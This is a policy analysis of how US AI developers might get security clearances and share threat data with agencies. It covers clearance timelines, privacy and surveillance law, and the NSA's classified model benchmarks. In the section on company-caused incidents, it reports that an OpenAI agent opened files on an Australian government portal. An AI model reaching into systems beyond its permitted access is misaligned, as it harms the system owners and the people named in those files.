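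DCSA hopes AI will speed up clearances. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes an official who described using AI to make "little tiny decisions" that then go to a human. AI would help developers most if it sped up adjudication, which takes 52% of the average wait for a Top Secret clearance and 59% for a Secret one.

Money is a smaller obstacle. A first Top Secret clearance costs the sponsoring agency over $5,000, and more if it pays for priority. The government pays even when the applicant works for a contractor. These figures come from *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a study by the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) of how the government could bring in outside experts during an AI crisis.

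### Clearing the company and its premises

A cleared employee can attend a briefing in a government building, but her company needs its own facility clearance to keep classified documents or run a secure terminal.

The usual route begins with a contract. A government buyer or a cleared contractor must sponsor the company and show that it needs classified information for a specific piece of work, according to the National Law Review's *Facility Clearances 101*. Once DCSA accepts the sponsorship, the company has 20 days to submit:

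- its founding and governance documents
- a chart of who owns and controls it, with percentages
- a security agreement with the government (DD Form 441)
- a declaration of foreign interests (SF-328)
- a list of its key managers.

The company also appoints a facility security officer to run its security programme. The key managers, who normally include the most senior executive and the security officer, need personal clearances at the same level as the company's. If none of them has one, a Top Secret facility clearance will probably take at least as long as their personal clearances. DCSA can grant interim approval.

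Foreign ownership can make the process longer. A company declares foreign shareholdings of 5% or more, foreign directors, foreign debts and large foreign revenues on the SF-328. DCSA looks at parent companies and investment funds as well as the applicant. A company with a foreign stake can still get a clearance, but the government may require protections. A board resolution may be enough for a small stake, while a foreign owner with real control may have to hand its voting rights to cleared American trustees or accept outside directors who protect the classified information.

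This matters for frontier developers because they have raised a lot of money abroad. SoftBank of Japan is among OpenAI's largest investors, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic. Neither country is an adversary, but DCSA would want to know what influence the investments bring. Anthropic went public in November 2026, so foreign funds can also buy its shares on the open market, and its answers on the form may change without any decision by its managers.

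A cleared company needs a SCIF to discuss the most sensitive intelligence on its own premises. The SCIF must have controlled entry, alarms, soundproofing and protection against electronic eavesdropping, and an accrediting official has to approve the design and inspect the finished room. A small room can easily cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a larger suite with its own secure network can cost millions. The company also needs an agency to sponsor the room, and that agency will ask how often anyone would use it.

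The largest developers probably have a head start in getting staff cleared. OpenAI has a deal to deploy its models in classified Pentagon settings, according to Mint's *Why Sam Altman Needs An Ex-US Army Secretary At OpenAI*. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes an arrangement that brought cleared Anthropic engineers into the NSA. This work gives both companies a reason to have cleared staff, but it doesn't give those staff a need to know about threats to their employers. A start-up that sells nothing to the government has no cleared staff and lacks this reason to have them.

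### The route without a classified contract

The government had the same problem with banks and power companies, which need classified warnings although most do no classified work. Three executive orders by President Obama created a way around it.

Executive Order 13549 of 2010 set up a programme, managed by the Department of Homeland Security, for sharing classified information with state and local governments and private firms. Clearances under the order stop at Secret unless the sponsoring agency decides a particular person needs a higher one. Executive Order 13636 of 2013 required the department to speed up clearances for staff at critical infrastructure companies. Executive Order 13691 of 2015 let the department decide on access for companies that join a designated infrastructure protection programme, so a company could get approval through a cooperation agreement instead of a purchase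 contract.

Under the first route, an official who works with the sector nominates an employee, the department agrees that she needs the classified information, and the ordinary investigation follows. She reads or hears it on government premises, so her company does not need a facility clearance.

AI developers can make a good case that they qualify through the information technology or communications sector. A developer that runs large data centres and sells its models to hospitals and banks looks at least as critical as many firms in those sectors. The number of AI company employees with clearances through the programme is not public.

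Developers have a weaker claim to faster clearances. The 2013 order gives priority to infrastructure where a cyber attack could cause a regional or national catastrophe, and it bars the department from listing commercial IT products or consumer IT services as such infrastructure. Officials could argue that a data centre is neither, but a chatbot looks very much like what the drafters meant to exclude. The president could settle the matter with a one-sentence amendment naming frontier AI developers.

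The limit to Secret clearances is another difficulty, since the best intelligence on a foreign spy service is likely to be Top Secret and compartmented. The NSA would have to justify a higher clearance for each person. It would also depend on CISA, which is short-staffed, unless it sponsored the clearances itself.

### What "expedited" could mean

**Priority in the queue** means the same checks sooner, so it does not lower the standard. The security risk is that other applicants wait longer, and one of them might be an engineer on a missile warning system. Priority also has to apply at every stage. If DCSA halved the investigation time for a Top Secret applicant, the average wait would drop from 243 days to about 195. Halving the decision time instead would cut it to 180.

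**Interim clearances** let people start work after a review of their forms and some initial checks. Experts told LawAI that this can save several months, and one said the Pentagon had recently cut the wait for an interim clearance to days or weeks. Another warned that some agencies restrict interim holders so heavily that the clearance is hardly worth having. The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80% of people undergoing vetting start work on a preliminary decision. However, only about half of agencies supplied data, and starting work does not necessarily mean getting access to intelligence.

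Interim clearance is a security risk because the holder sees secrets before investigators have spoken to people who know her. A foreign intelligence service that had placed someone with a clean record inside an AI company would benefit. Interim access can also last longer than intended. In January 2025 Trump authorised interim Top Secret access for new White House staff for up to six months, and Homeland Security News Wire reported that one aide worked there for more than a year without completing the normal process. An interim clearance for AI staff should therefore expire automatically and cover only named subjects.

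**Recognizing an existing clearance** is the quickest option when it works. Within the Pentagon, DCSA takes about two days to accept someone the government has already vetted. Between agencies it can take weeks or months, even for someone whose old clearance was higher, and LawAI heard that contractors' staff may have more trouble than officials. The new agency inherits any mistakes the old one made, although continuous vetting should catch some. Developers have hired many former intelligence officers, but anyone who has been without access for more than 24 months needs a new clearance.

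**One-time access**, such as the FBI's one-day clearances for bank staff in 2013, can be arranged in days. The agency knows little about the people it briefs, so it has to limit what it tells them.

**Borrowed government rooms** save the company from building a SCIF. They pose the lowest security risk of the five options because the agency keeps control of the documents and the room. But the security chief has to travel there, and a hostile intelligence service watching an FBI office may notice her sudden visits.

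Starting a new channel with borrowed secure rooms and people who already have clearances is sensible because neither requires the government to lower its standards. Interim access is easier to defend for a warning about suspicious servers than for a warning that would expose a human source.

### Staff who are not American citizens

With few exceptions, only US citizens can hold clearances. LawAI set the issue aside as too large for its study but noted that immigrants make up a large share of the top AI talent in the United States. MacroPolo, a think tank, estimated that in 2022 about 38% of leading AI researchers at US institutions had come from China and 37% from the United States. It based this on where they earned their first degrees, so some of the 38% will have become citizens since. Security teams may well also have a higher share of US citizens than research teams. Still, the person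 who best understands an attack on a developer's training system could easily be ineligible for the clearance needed to receive classified information about it.

Permanent residents can become citizens, usually after five years, but the process has slowed. Citizenship approvals fell 72% in the first eight months of 2026 compared with a year earlier, the backlog grew from about 500,000 to more than 800,000, and the average wait reached nearly 13 months, according to the Hindustan Times' *US citizenship approvals plunge 72%; with staggering 13-month average wait time* (2026). A resident who applied today would therefore wait about 13 months for citizenship and another eight for a Top Secret clearance. Even a citizen may be refused a clearance, for example if an adjudicator worries that the Chinese government could pressure the applicant's parents in Shanghai.

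Executive Order 12968, which President Clinton signed in 1995, makes a narrow exception for foreign nationals with special expertise. An agency may give such a person limited access for a specific project if it can investigate their previous ten years, and it may share only what the United States would release to that person's government. For contractors' staff, the government calls this a limited access authorization. It goes no higher than Secret and can be granted only if no suitable American is readily available. It also excludes intelligence information, which makes it nearly useless for a channel meant to share intelligence.

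The other exception involves allied governments. A British or Canadian employee may hold a clearance from her own country, and the US shares a great deal of intelligence with both countries. A US agency could in principle send her government a releasable report, and that government could then brief her. This would be slow, and her government would have to agree that she needed to know.

The citizenship requirement for clearances can disrupt a team. Suppose a developer's head of network security is an Indian citizen and one of her junior engineers is the only cleared American in the group. The engineer learns that a foreign service has broken into a supplier. He can ask her to disconnect the supplier but can't tell her why, so she has to decide whether to risk an outage on his word. If this happens often, she may feel that the company trusts him more than her. Good tear lines help because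 they let her act on an unclassified instruction from the agency rather than from her subordinate.

Hiring only citizens for such jobs may be illegal. US law generally forbids employers to discriminate by citizenship status against citizens, refugees and many permanent residents, unless a law, executive order or government contract requires it. A voluntary partnership with the NSA might not qualify for that exception. The safer course is to choose a few roles that need access and leave the rest of the team open to everyone.

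Drug use can also make it hard for citizens to get cleared. Cannabis is legal in California but not under federal law, and agencies often reject applicants who have used an illegal drug within the past year. LawAI found that some agencies overlook use from several years ago while others tolerate almost none. It suggested common guidelines and wider use of waivers for people with rare skills, though federal law bars agencies from granting waivers to current unlawful drug users.

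### Clearances in a crisis and the Strategic Reserve

Clearance delays are most harmful in an emergency. According to LawAI, the government would need outside experts within days or weeks in a crisis such as the theft of model weights or an AI agent spreading across networks. LawAI found that even the faster government hiring routes routinely take three to six months. A Secret clearance takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence takes at least six months and often a year or more.

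It proposed vetting experts before they were needed. Agencies could sign "zero-hour" contracts with experts, who would be vetted, keep their usual jobs and bill the government only when it called them in. This might also help with a classified channel. If the NSA hired a developer's engineers in this way to advise on attacks against AI systems, the contract could provide the sponsor and the specific need that a facility clearance requires. However, the advisory work would have to be genuine, and the channel would again depend on a contract that the government could end.

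LawAI also proposed a National AI Reserve Corps, a pool of cleared experts who would train together, perhaps twice a year, and serve for up to 130 days in any 365. The White House adopted a similar idea in section 5(b) of NSPM-11, which gave the Office of Personnel Management 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to "initiate efforts to establish" an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of people from outside government. ARI's *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent* reads this as an admission that the government can't permanently hire the experts it would need in a crisis.

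A law firm's client alert on Mondaq points out that the order does not explain how the reserve will be created. The order also does not guarantee clearances for members, although Horizon describes the reserve as a vetted pool. The office could meet the deadline to "initiate efforts" without enrolling anyone. Small Wars Journal calls the idea "novel and untested" and lists clearance times, private-sector pay and conflicts over intellectual property as obstacles.

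The new reserve has a precedent. During the Cold War the government kept a National Defense Executive Reserve of volunteers, mostly from industry, for use in a national emergency, but never activated it. A 1983 report found few members, patchy recruitment and training, very little money and no clear jobs for members, according to LawAI, and the reserve lost its funding after the Cold War. The new reserve could avoid these problems with a budget and regular exercises, but NSPM-11 guarantees neither.

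A reserve would be an awkward substitute for a classified channel. A reservist from OpenAI would be working for the government while on duty. If she learned of a plot against OpenAI, she could not simply tell her colleagues, and a criminal conflict-of-interest law might bar her from the case because the outcome could affect the value of her shares. The reserve could still help indirectly, since more people at AI companies would already have clearances and an agency could later approve some of them to receive warnings.

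### Twelve people at one developer

Suppose a mid-sized developer wants twelve people cleared to Top Secret. It has found an agency to sponsor them, and all who can apply do so on 4 January 2027. The example uses the average times given above.

| Team | People | Clearance to transfer | Can apply now | Must wait to apply | Not citizens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Threat intelligence | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
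| Safety testing | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leadership | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **12** | **1** | **7** | **1** | **3** |
| Likely date | | January or February 2027 | About 4 September 2027 | About the end of May 2028 | October 2028 at the earliest |

Only one employee can be cleared quickly, a security engineer who left the NSA 14 months ago, within the 24-month limit. Seven other citizens must go through the full clearance process. The ninth citizen, a safety tester, last used cannabis on 1 October 2026 and will wait a year before applying. One of the three foreigners, an Indian permanent resident, can apply for citizenship immediately and might have a clearance by October 2028. The other two, a Canadian and a Chinese citizen on temporary visas, have no realistic date for getting one.

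For the first eight months, the company has one cleared person. If the other seven clearances take the average 243 days, it will have eight by early September, though some will probably take longer. If the work requires access to compartmented intelligence, the wait could extend into 2028. If the agency accepted Secret clearances instead, the seven could expect an answer around 20 July. If it granted interim clearances within 45 days, the government's future target for most preliminary decisions at this level, they could begin on 18 February with limited access.

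The eight new investigations would cost the government at least $40,000, less than many developers pay one engineer for two months. The sponsor is more likely to object to the number of people than to the price. It might readily accept the security and threat intelligence staff, and accept the two leaders because they would have to approve an expensive response. But it might ask why a safety tester needs to know which foreign unit is trying to break in.

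Suppose the former NSA engineer and one of the threat analysts leave on 4 October 2027. Their access through the company ends that day, but they must still keep what they learned secret. Another employer with a sponsor could take over their clearances, which makes them attractive to rivals. The company now has six cleared people instead of eight, and only one of them is on the threat intelligence team, so nobody on that team can take a secret call when he is on holiday. A replacement who started the clearance process from scratch on 4 October would be ready around 3 June 2028.

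If the engineer had left in March instead, the company might have had nobody cleared to receive a warning until September. It could have reduced that risk by hiring a second person with a recent clearance at the start. Alternatively, it could have asked the agency to clear two extra people in January, which would have cost the government a little over $10,000.

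## What companies may hand to the agencies

A security clearance lets an employee receive classified information from the government, but cybersecurity, privacy and antitrust law determine what she may tell the government about her company's customers. Anthropic's 2025 proposal did not specify what companies should withhold. Developers already publish reports on state hackers, but these reports can omit the names and conversations that an investigator would most like to see.

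An agency might want five kinds of information from a developer.

| Information | Example | Main legal limit |
|---|---|---|
| Technical indicators | The address of a server that attackers use | The company must remove unrelated personal details |
| Account details | The name and payment card behind an account | A 1986 privacy law restricts giving customer records to the government |
| Prompts and outputs | A hacker's conversation with the model | The same law, and sometimes the Fourth Amendment |
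| Findings about its own models | A new way around a model's safeguards | Few, apart from contracts |
| Its own incidents | A break-in, or an AI agent that attacks someone else's computer | Few, but prosecutors may use the report |

### The 2015 Act

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives developers their clearest permission to share information. Its text, in the U.S. Code's *Cybersecurity* (2024) chapter, allows a company to share a "cyber threat indicator" with the government or another company for a cybersecurity purpose "notwithstanding any other provision of law", so the permission overrides privacy statutes. PolicyRisk's plain-language summary describes an indicator as information needed to describe or identify things such as malicious scanning, a vulnerability, a way to get past a defence, the servers that control an attack, or stolen data.

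If a company follows the Act when it shares indicators, courts must dismiss lawsuits over the sharing. Competitors may exchange indicators without breaking antitrust law, and agencies must withhold them from freedom-of-information requests. The company does not waive trade secret protection or legal privilege by sharing. Agencies may not use an indicator to regulate the company's lawful activities, although they may draw on it when writing new cybersecurity rules.

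Before sharing, the company must remove any personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat, or use software that does so. The government may use what it receives only for listed purposes, which include cybersecurity, responding to specific threats of death, serious injury or serious economic harm, and prosecuting crimes such as computer fraud, espionage and trade-secret theft.

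All of this requires a cybersecurity threat, which the U.S. Code (2024) defines as an action on or through an information system that may lead to an unauthorized effort to harm the security of a system or the information on it. Using Claude to break into a bank's computers clearly qualifies. Using it to write propaganda or plan a biological weapon probably does not, because neither involves attacking a computer. The China-linked operation that used Claude to track Uyghurs may fall outside the definition for the same reason.

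Distillation is a harder case because the definition excludes conduct that solely breaks consumer terms of service, which might describe a person who subscribes honestly and trains a model on the answers. The Chinese campaigns also used fraudulent accounts and evaded developers' blocks, so a developer could argue that they went beyond a breach of terms. Its lawyers might still hesitate to send a rival the names of suspicious resellers, since the antitrust exemption does not cover customer lists. This helps explain why the large developers shared so little about distillation. Mitch and colleagues recommend expanding the Act's definitions to include vulnerabilities specific to AI.

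The Act also does not override contracts, such as a developer's promise to a hospital not to pass on the hospital's data.

### Why the NSA is an awkward recipient

NSPM-11 gives the NSA a leading role in threat-sharing partnerships, but Congress designed the 2015 Act around the Department of Homeland Security. A company that sends the government an indicator electronically must generally use Homeland Security's system to get the protection from lawsuits. The president may choose a second agency to run such a system, but the Act excludes the Defense Department and the NSA.

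An engineer who emails an indicator straight to the AI Security Center may therefore be acting lawfully while leaving her company open to a lawsuit. She can avoid this risk by sending it to Homeland Security first. The department's system must automatically pass it on to several other departments, including Defense. The Act then lets the company discuss that indicator with another agency to explain the threat or develop a defence, so she could call the NSA the same day. It is less clear whether the company is protected if she first mentions the indicator aloud in a SCIF, because the rule about Homeland Security's system refers only to electronic sharing.

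The Act does not permit an agency to withhold indicators from a company because it gave none in return, or to make a contract conditional on sharing. This partly answers the worry that "voluntary" partnerships will come with pressure. However, the clause means only that the 2015 Act does not authorize these practices, rather than that they are banned, and an agency might claim authority for them under another law.

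### Whether the Act is still in force

Congress originally set the Act to expire on 30 September 2025. It lapsed during that autumn's government shutdown and again in early 2026, before Trump signed a renewal on 3 February. That renewal covered the gap retroactively and ran to 30 September 2026, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). In September, Congress put another extension into a stopgap funding bill, as Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reported. That extension expires on 11 December 2026.

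The Act is in force for the first eleven days of December, and after that only if Congress renews it again. Indicators that companies share before a lapse keep their protection. Anything they share afterwards would be protected only if Congress again made the renewal retroactive.

The House has passed a longer extension of the cyber threat-sharing law, through 2035, as section 1706 of its annual defence bill. The section would also define AI, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. That definition might settle some of the doubts about developers. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that banks, utilities and other industries support the section. In the Senate, a July vote to begin debating the defence bill failed, and The Legal 500's *The 2026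 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future in mid-November as uncertain.

Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, is a separate obstacle. He has vowed to block any renewal unless it bars the agency CISA from countering online disinformation, according to the news site The Record.

Reports disagree about how much harm a lapse does. The Record wrote that the 2025 lapse left federal officials unaware of the full scope of threats to infrastructure, whereas Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* found that the effect on sharing appeared limited. A comment by Ari Schwartz, cybersecurity director at the law firm Venable, may reconcile them. He expected sharing to involve more lawyers and go more slowly, "particularly new sharing agreements", according to Engadget's *Congress let a key cybersecurity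 law expire this week*. A lapse would probably slow AI developers, who would be signing new agreements with the NSA, more than banks, which have ten years of practice and could carry on much as before. The Treasury's Gold Eagle clearinghouse is also new, and industry associations told House leaders that it depends on the Act's protections.

### Customer records and conversations

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 covers companies that carry, store or process communications for the public. According to the text published by FindLaw, unless an exception applies, these companies may not knowingly give the contents of a customer's communications to anyone or give other customer records to a government body.

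Several exceptions matter to AI developers:

- The customer consents.
- The disclosure is necessary to protect the provider's own rights or property.
- The provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay.
- The provider came across the contents inadvertently and they appear to concern a crime, in which case it may give them to a law enforcement agency.

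The emergency exception would fit a plan to shut down a hospital's ventilators, but not the theft of a model. The property exception fits an attack on the developer better than an attack on someone else. The exception for inadvertent discovery fits poorly when a company's safety team searches for abuse on purpose.

A company may give customer records, other than the contents of communications, to anyone outside government. So OpenAI could more easily tell Google than the FBI which payment card a suspected spy used, but it could not normally show Google the suspect's conversations.

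Congress wrote the law with email and rented computers in mind, so whether it applies to chatbots is unsettled. A developer arguably processes data for the public, which would bring it under the law. But one part of the ban on disclosing contents applies only if the provider has no permission to read them for other purposes. Many developers reserve the right to review conversations for safety or training, so that part may not apply to them. A cautious company would assume that the law covers its users, because they could sue if it wrongly assumed otherwise.

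The 2015 Act can override these limits for information that qualifies as a threat indicator. If a hacker pastes malicious code into a prompt, the developer may send that code to the government. The rest of the conversation, such as a request for travel advice, is not an indicator.

### When a company becomes the government's agent

The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches by the government, so the government usually needs a warrant to search private conversations. The amendment does not apply to a company that searches its own systems for its own reasons, but it does if the company is acting as the government's agent.

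In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court considered federal rules under which railways tested staff for drugs and alcohol after certain incidents. Some of the tests were optional for the railways, but the government had removed legal barriers to them and made plain that it wanted the results. The Court held that this involvement was enough for the Fourth Amendment to apply. The Fourth Amendment could therefore apply to an NSA partnership even if the partnership is called voluntary.

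Lower courts commonly consider whether the government knew about a search and went along with it, and whether the company meant to help the government or pursue its own aims. A developer that looks for hackers so it can ban them has an obvious aim of its own. It is harder to argue that the developer is pursuing its own aim if an agency supplies the names and wants a report.

Suppose the NSA gives a developer's cleared head of security ten internet addresses that belong to a foreign service. If she searches for them to protect the company's models, the search is probably private. If the NSA asks her to read the conversations of everyone who used those addresses and report back, she is close to running a search for the government. Even asking engineers to call an official with the results after acting on a tip could be legally risky if the results include Americans' conversations. An agency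 could reduce the risk by asking only whether the tip was useful and getting a court order if it wants more.

The government also faces limits on how it may search what a company hands over voluntarily. Under *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), officials without a warrant may repeat a private search but may not go significantly further. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software had matched one image in an email to known child abuse material. AOL forwarded the email to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, where an analyst opened it and looked at three other attachments. A federal appeals court treated the center as an arm or agent of the government and held that the analyst had searched further than AOL. If an AI developer's software flags one message and the company sends an agency the whole conversation unread, the agency could face the same objection if it reads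 the rest.

### What agencies may do with data about Americans

Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, lets intelligence agencies collect, keep and share information about "US persons" only under procedures the Attorney General has approved. US persons include citizens, permanent residents and most American companies. The procedures allow agencies to keep information for purposes such as foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. Pentagon rules, which apply to the NSA, generally give an agency up to five years to decide whether it may keep the information permanently. When the NSA reports on foreign communications, it normally replaces an American's name with a phrase like "a US person" unless readers need the name to understand the intelligence.

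NSPM-11 left these procedures in place, but its wording worries civil-liberties groups. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC objects that the memorandum refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", although constitutional protections also cover non-citizens in the United States. It adds that Biden's memorandum came with a detailed framework for protecting rights when agencies use AI, and that Trump's replacement has none. EPIC's main concern is how agencies use AI, but the difference between a citizen and a US person would matter just as much for customer data, because many of a developer's customers are permanent residents.

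### Fifty suspicious accounts

Suppose a developer notices fifty accounts using its model to map a power company's network and write code to break in. The accounts share servers and working hours, and the developer suspects a foreign intelligence service. Forty-seven appear to belong to foreigners abroad, and three to Americans.

The developer should first finish its own investigation, ban the accounts it is sure about and record why it investigated. That record would help show that no agency had directed the search. If the developer believes an attack could soon kill or injure people, it can use the emergency exception and call the FBI at once. Otherwise it has to sort the material.

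| Information | The 47 foreign accounts | The three American accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Server addresses, malware, timing | Send now | Send now if they relate to the attack |
| Malicious prompts and the code the model wrote | Send now as indicators | Send now, without anything unrelated |
| Names, emails and payment details | Send only what is needed to identify the threat; otherwise wait for a subpoena or court order | The same, after checking whether each holder was involved |
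| All other conversations | Wait for a warrant or a foreign-intelligence order | Wait for a warrant or an order naming the person |

The Stored Communications Act does not distinguish between American and foreign customers, so the developer cannot simply hand over everything about the 47. But the agencies have more ways to demand data about foreigners abroad. The Fourth Amendment generally does not protect them, and Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government require American providers to hand over their communications without an individual warrant. Section 702 has had its own renewal problems. According to a May 2026 essay from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026), existing approvals may continue through a lapse, but the government could not seek new ones.

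Each of the three Americans needs separate treatment.

The first account belongs to a dentist in Ohio whose password the hackers stole. His name adds nothing to the description of the threat, so the developer should remove it. The developer can also tell him about the theft and ask for his consent to share the records. If he agrees, it can give them to investigators without a court order.

The second account belongs to a student who happened to use the same commercial privacy service as the hackers. Her prompts are about organic chemistry and have nothing to do with the power company. Once the developer realises this, it should remove everything about her from the report. If it has already sent her details, it should tell the agencies about the mistake. The 2015 Act requires the government to have procedures for destroying personal information that it knows is unrelated to an authorized use.

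**The reseller.** The third belongs to a man in Texas who appears to rent accounts to the hackers and know what they do with them. The developer can include his name if it is directly related to the threat. But a strong suspicion about him does not make his whole history with the model an indicator. The FBI can get his basic account details with a subpoena and his conversations with a warrant. If it has probable cause to believe he is an agent of a foreign power, it can instead ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court for an order. Section 702 is unavailable because it bars targeting anyone in the United States.

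The developer may not know at first which of the three is which. The 2015 Act requires it to remove only personal information it *knows* to be unrelated, so it could lawfully send all three names in a hurry and find out later that two were innocent. A stricter agreement could require it to replace names that look American with code numbers. The FBI could then ask for the name behind a number if it had legal grounds. This would slow investigators a little in the case of the Texan but would keep the dentist and the student out of government files.

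If the NSA tells the developer's cleared head of security that the hackers are also using four other servers, she can search for those servers to protect the company. If the search turns up a fourth American, she should treat that person's conversations as she treated the Texan's, even though she now knows classified information about the servers and is under more pressure to help.

### Incidents that a company causes

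Companies find it hardest to report on themselves. In August 2026 OpenAI learned that one of its AI agents had opened files on an Australian government portal. It told the Australian government on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days after finding out.

During that time the Australians could not search the right logs for traces of the agent, close the gap it had used or decide whether to warn anyone named in the files. OpenAI may have spent some of the time working out what the agent had done. Even so, a short first notice giving the portal's address and the time of access would have let the Australians start their own investigation.

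No general US law requires a developer to tell a foreign government about such an incident. The laws that come closest have other targets:

- The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 provides for infrastructure operators to report serious incidents within 72 hours, under rules that CISA has to write. It is about attacks on the operator's own systems.
- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives frontier developers 15 days to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Most of its categories require death, injury or a catastrophic risk, so opening files on a portal would probably not count.

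Mitch and colleagues include a 72-hour reporting rule in one of their model regimes for AI developers. If OpenAI had followed such a rule, it would have reported the incident by 3 September, at least a week earlier than it did. But under that regime, developers report to an American regulator, and the example incidents are mostly break-ins at the developer. To help Australia, a rule would have to cover harm that a developer's agents do to others and require the company to notify the victim directly.

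A classified channel would have made less difference. OpenAI's logs were not secret, and Australia's cyber agency takes reports by telephone. A standing relationship with the NSA might have helped OpenAI find the right Australian official quickly, since the US and Australia share intelligence through the Five Eyes. It might also have caused delay if American officials had wanted to confer before telling Australia. In this kind of incident, the company should first call the victim directly.

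The 2015 Act would have given OpenAI little protection. It permits companies to share information with the US government and "non-Federal entities", a term that excludes foreign powers, so it doesn't protect a company from lawsuits for notifying a foreign government. The US government may also use an indicator to prosecute computer fraud, so a company that reports a break-in by its own agent could be supplying evidence against itself.

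The administration's task force has discussed how infrastructure operators could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. Full immunity would go too far for AI developers, because it would weaken their reason to control their agents. A narrower rule could bar prosecutors and regulators from using a prompt, honest report as evidence but still let them build a case from other sources. Companies would then have less to lose by reporting early, and a company that hid an incident would get no protection.

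### A way around warrants?

The main civil-liberties objection is that agencies could use a classified channel to get private conversations without a warrant. People ask chatbots about their health, marriages, politics and legal troubles. A developer that depends on the government for contracts or export permissions may hand over more than it has to, and no judge reviews a "voluntary" disclosure. If the disclosure happens in a classified meeting, the customer will probably never learn of it. Someone who later faces trial might not find out that the case began with a tip from an AI company, and so could not challenge the search.

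The objection also applies to accused attackers, who, like the Texan in the example, may have a good explanation. American Banker's *Key cybersecurity law expires, leaving banks exposed* notes that sharing threat information raises concerns about their privacy, especially that of American citizens whom no court has convicted.

Supporters can reply that the law already limits sharing to narrow categories, requires companies to remove unrelated personal details, and restricts what agencies may do with the rest. It also provides for audits, including regular inspector general reports. The Government Accountability Office found that seven lead agencies had fully implemented the Act's requirements, including the removal of personal information, according to Biometric Update's *Will Congress reaffirm US cyber threat sharing framework before it's too late*.

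This is a good answer for technical indicators. The address of a malicious server reveals little about anyone's private life and could be useless after a delay of a few days. The answer is weaker for conversations. The GAO's audit covered a system built mainly for machine data, such as addresses and malware, which software can check for stray names. A prompt is written in ordinary language, so someone has to read it to decide which sentences concern the attack.

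The audits also leave out emergency disclosures to the NSA. Under the Stored Communications Act, the Attorney General must tell Congress each year how many accounts were the subject of emergency disclosures to the Justice Department. If a developer gave conversations to the NSA's AI Security Center in an emergency, the count would not include the accounts involved.

A channel could meet most of the objection by excluding customers' conversations. Developers would use it to share indicators, findings about their models and reports of their own incidents. An agency that wanted a customer's name or conversations would go through the FBI and the courts, except in emergencies, and the government would publish the number of requests and emergency disclosures each year. The agencies would lose some speed and some leads that fall short of the standard for a warrant. That loss matters when a foreign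 intelligence service is recruiting through a chatbot, which may not count as a cybersecurity threat. But the government already has tools for foreigners abroad and for suspected foreign agents at home, and a judge can approve a warrant within hours.

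## Telling a developer what secret tests found

A developer can give the government a whole unreleased model, as well as a customer's records. Under Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, the NSA uses secret tests to measure how well such a model can hack. The order largely lets the agencies decide how much of the result the developer sees.

### Section 3 step by step

Section 3 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up the following process with other agencies.

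1. The agencies build a classified benchmark, a set of tests for comparing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models.
2. They choose a threshold on it.
3. The NSA director decides which models are above the threshold and designates them "covered frontier models". He must first consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology assistant and the director of CISA.
4. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".
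5. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". A draft in May had allowed 90 days.
6. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The last part of the section says that none of this authorizes a mandatory licence for new models.

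The 30 days cover the period before release to trusted partners, so the general public may have to wait longer. The order does not define "as appropriate", so an agency could give a developer the full logs of every test, a single score or nothing. The developer could not sue for more, because the order creates no enforceable rights.

Developers can decline to hand over a model, but Breaking Defense (2026) points out that they cannot opt out of the NSA's benchmarking. Once a model is on sale, the NSA could presumably test it as any other customer could. A developer that stayed out of the programme might therefore still have its model designated, and would have even less claim to an explanation.

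### What has happened since August

The framework for voluntary access was due on 1 August. Two days later, a White House official said it was complete, but would not describe its contents. The framework is unclassified, unlike the benchmark and the threshold, but the official said that didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

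On 4 August officials went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies. Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people briefed on that meeting. *Scoop* (2026), an Axios report, cites them as saying that the framework defines a covered model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".

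This definition fits poorly with the order, which relies on a score in a hacking test. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, could score above the threshold and still fall outside the framework. A closed model that was poor at hacking but good at biology might count as a national security risk, although the test would not show it. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials told the companies they were considering adding open-weight models to the framework.

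Companies that weren't invited had more reason to be confused. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework, and that even firms that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model. A small developer could ask the government whether its model was covered, but it would be offering its most valuable property on terms it had not read. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* predicted that uninvited companies would find it hard to decide whether to take part.

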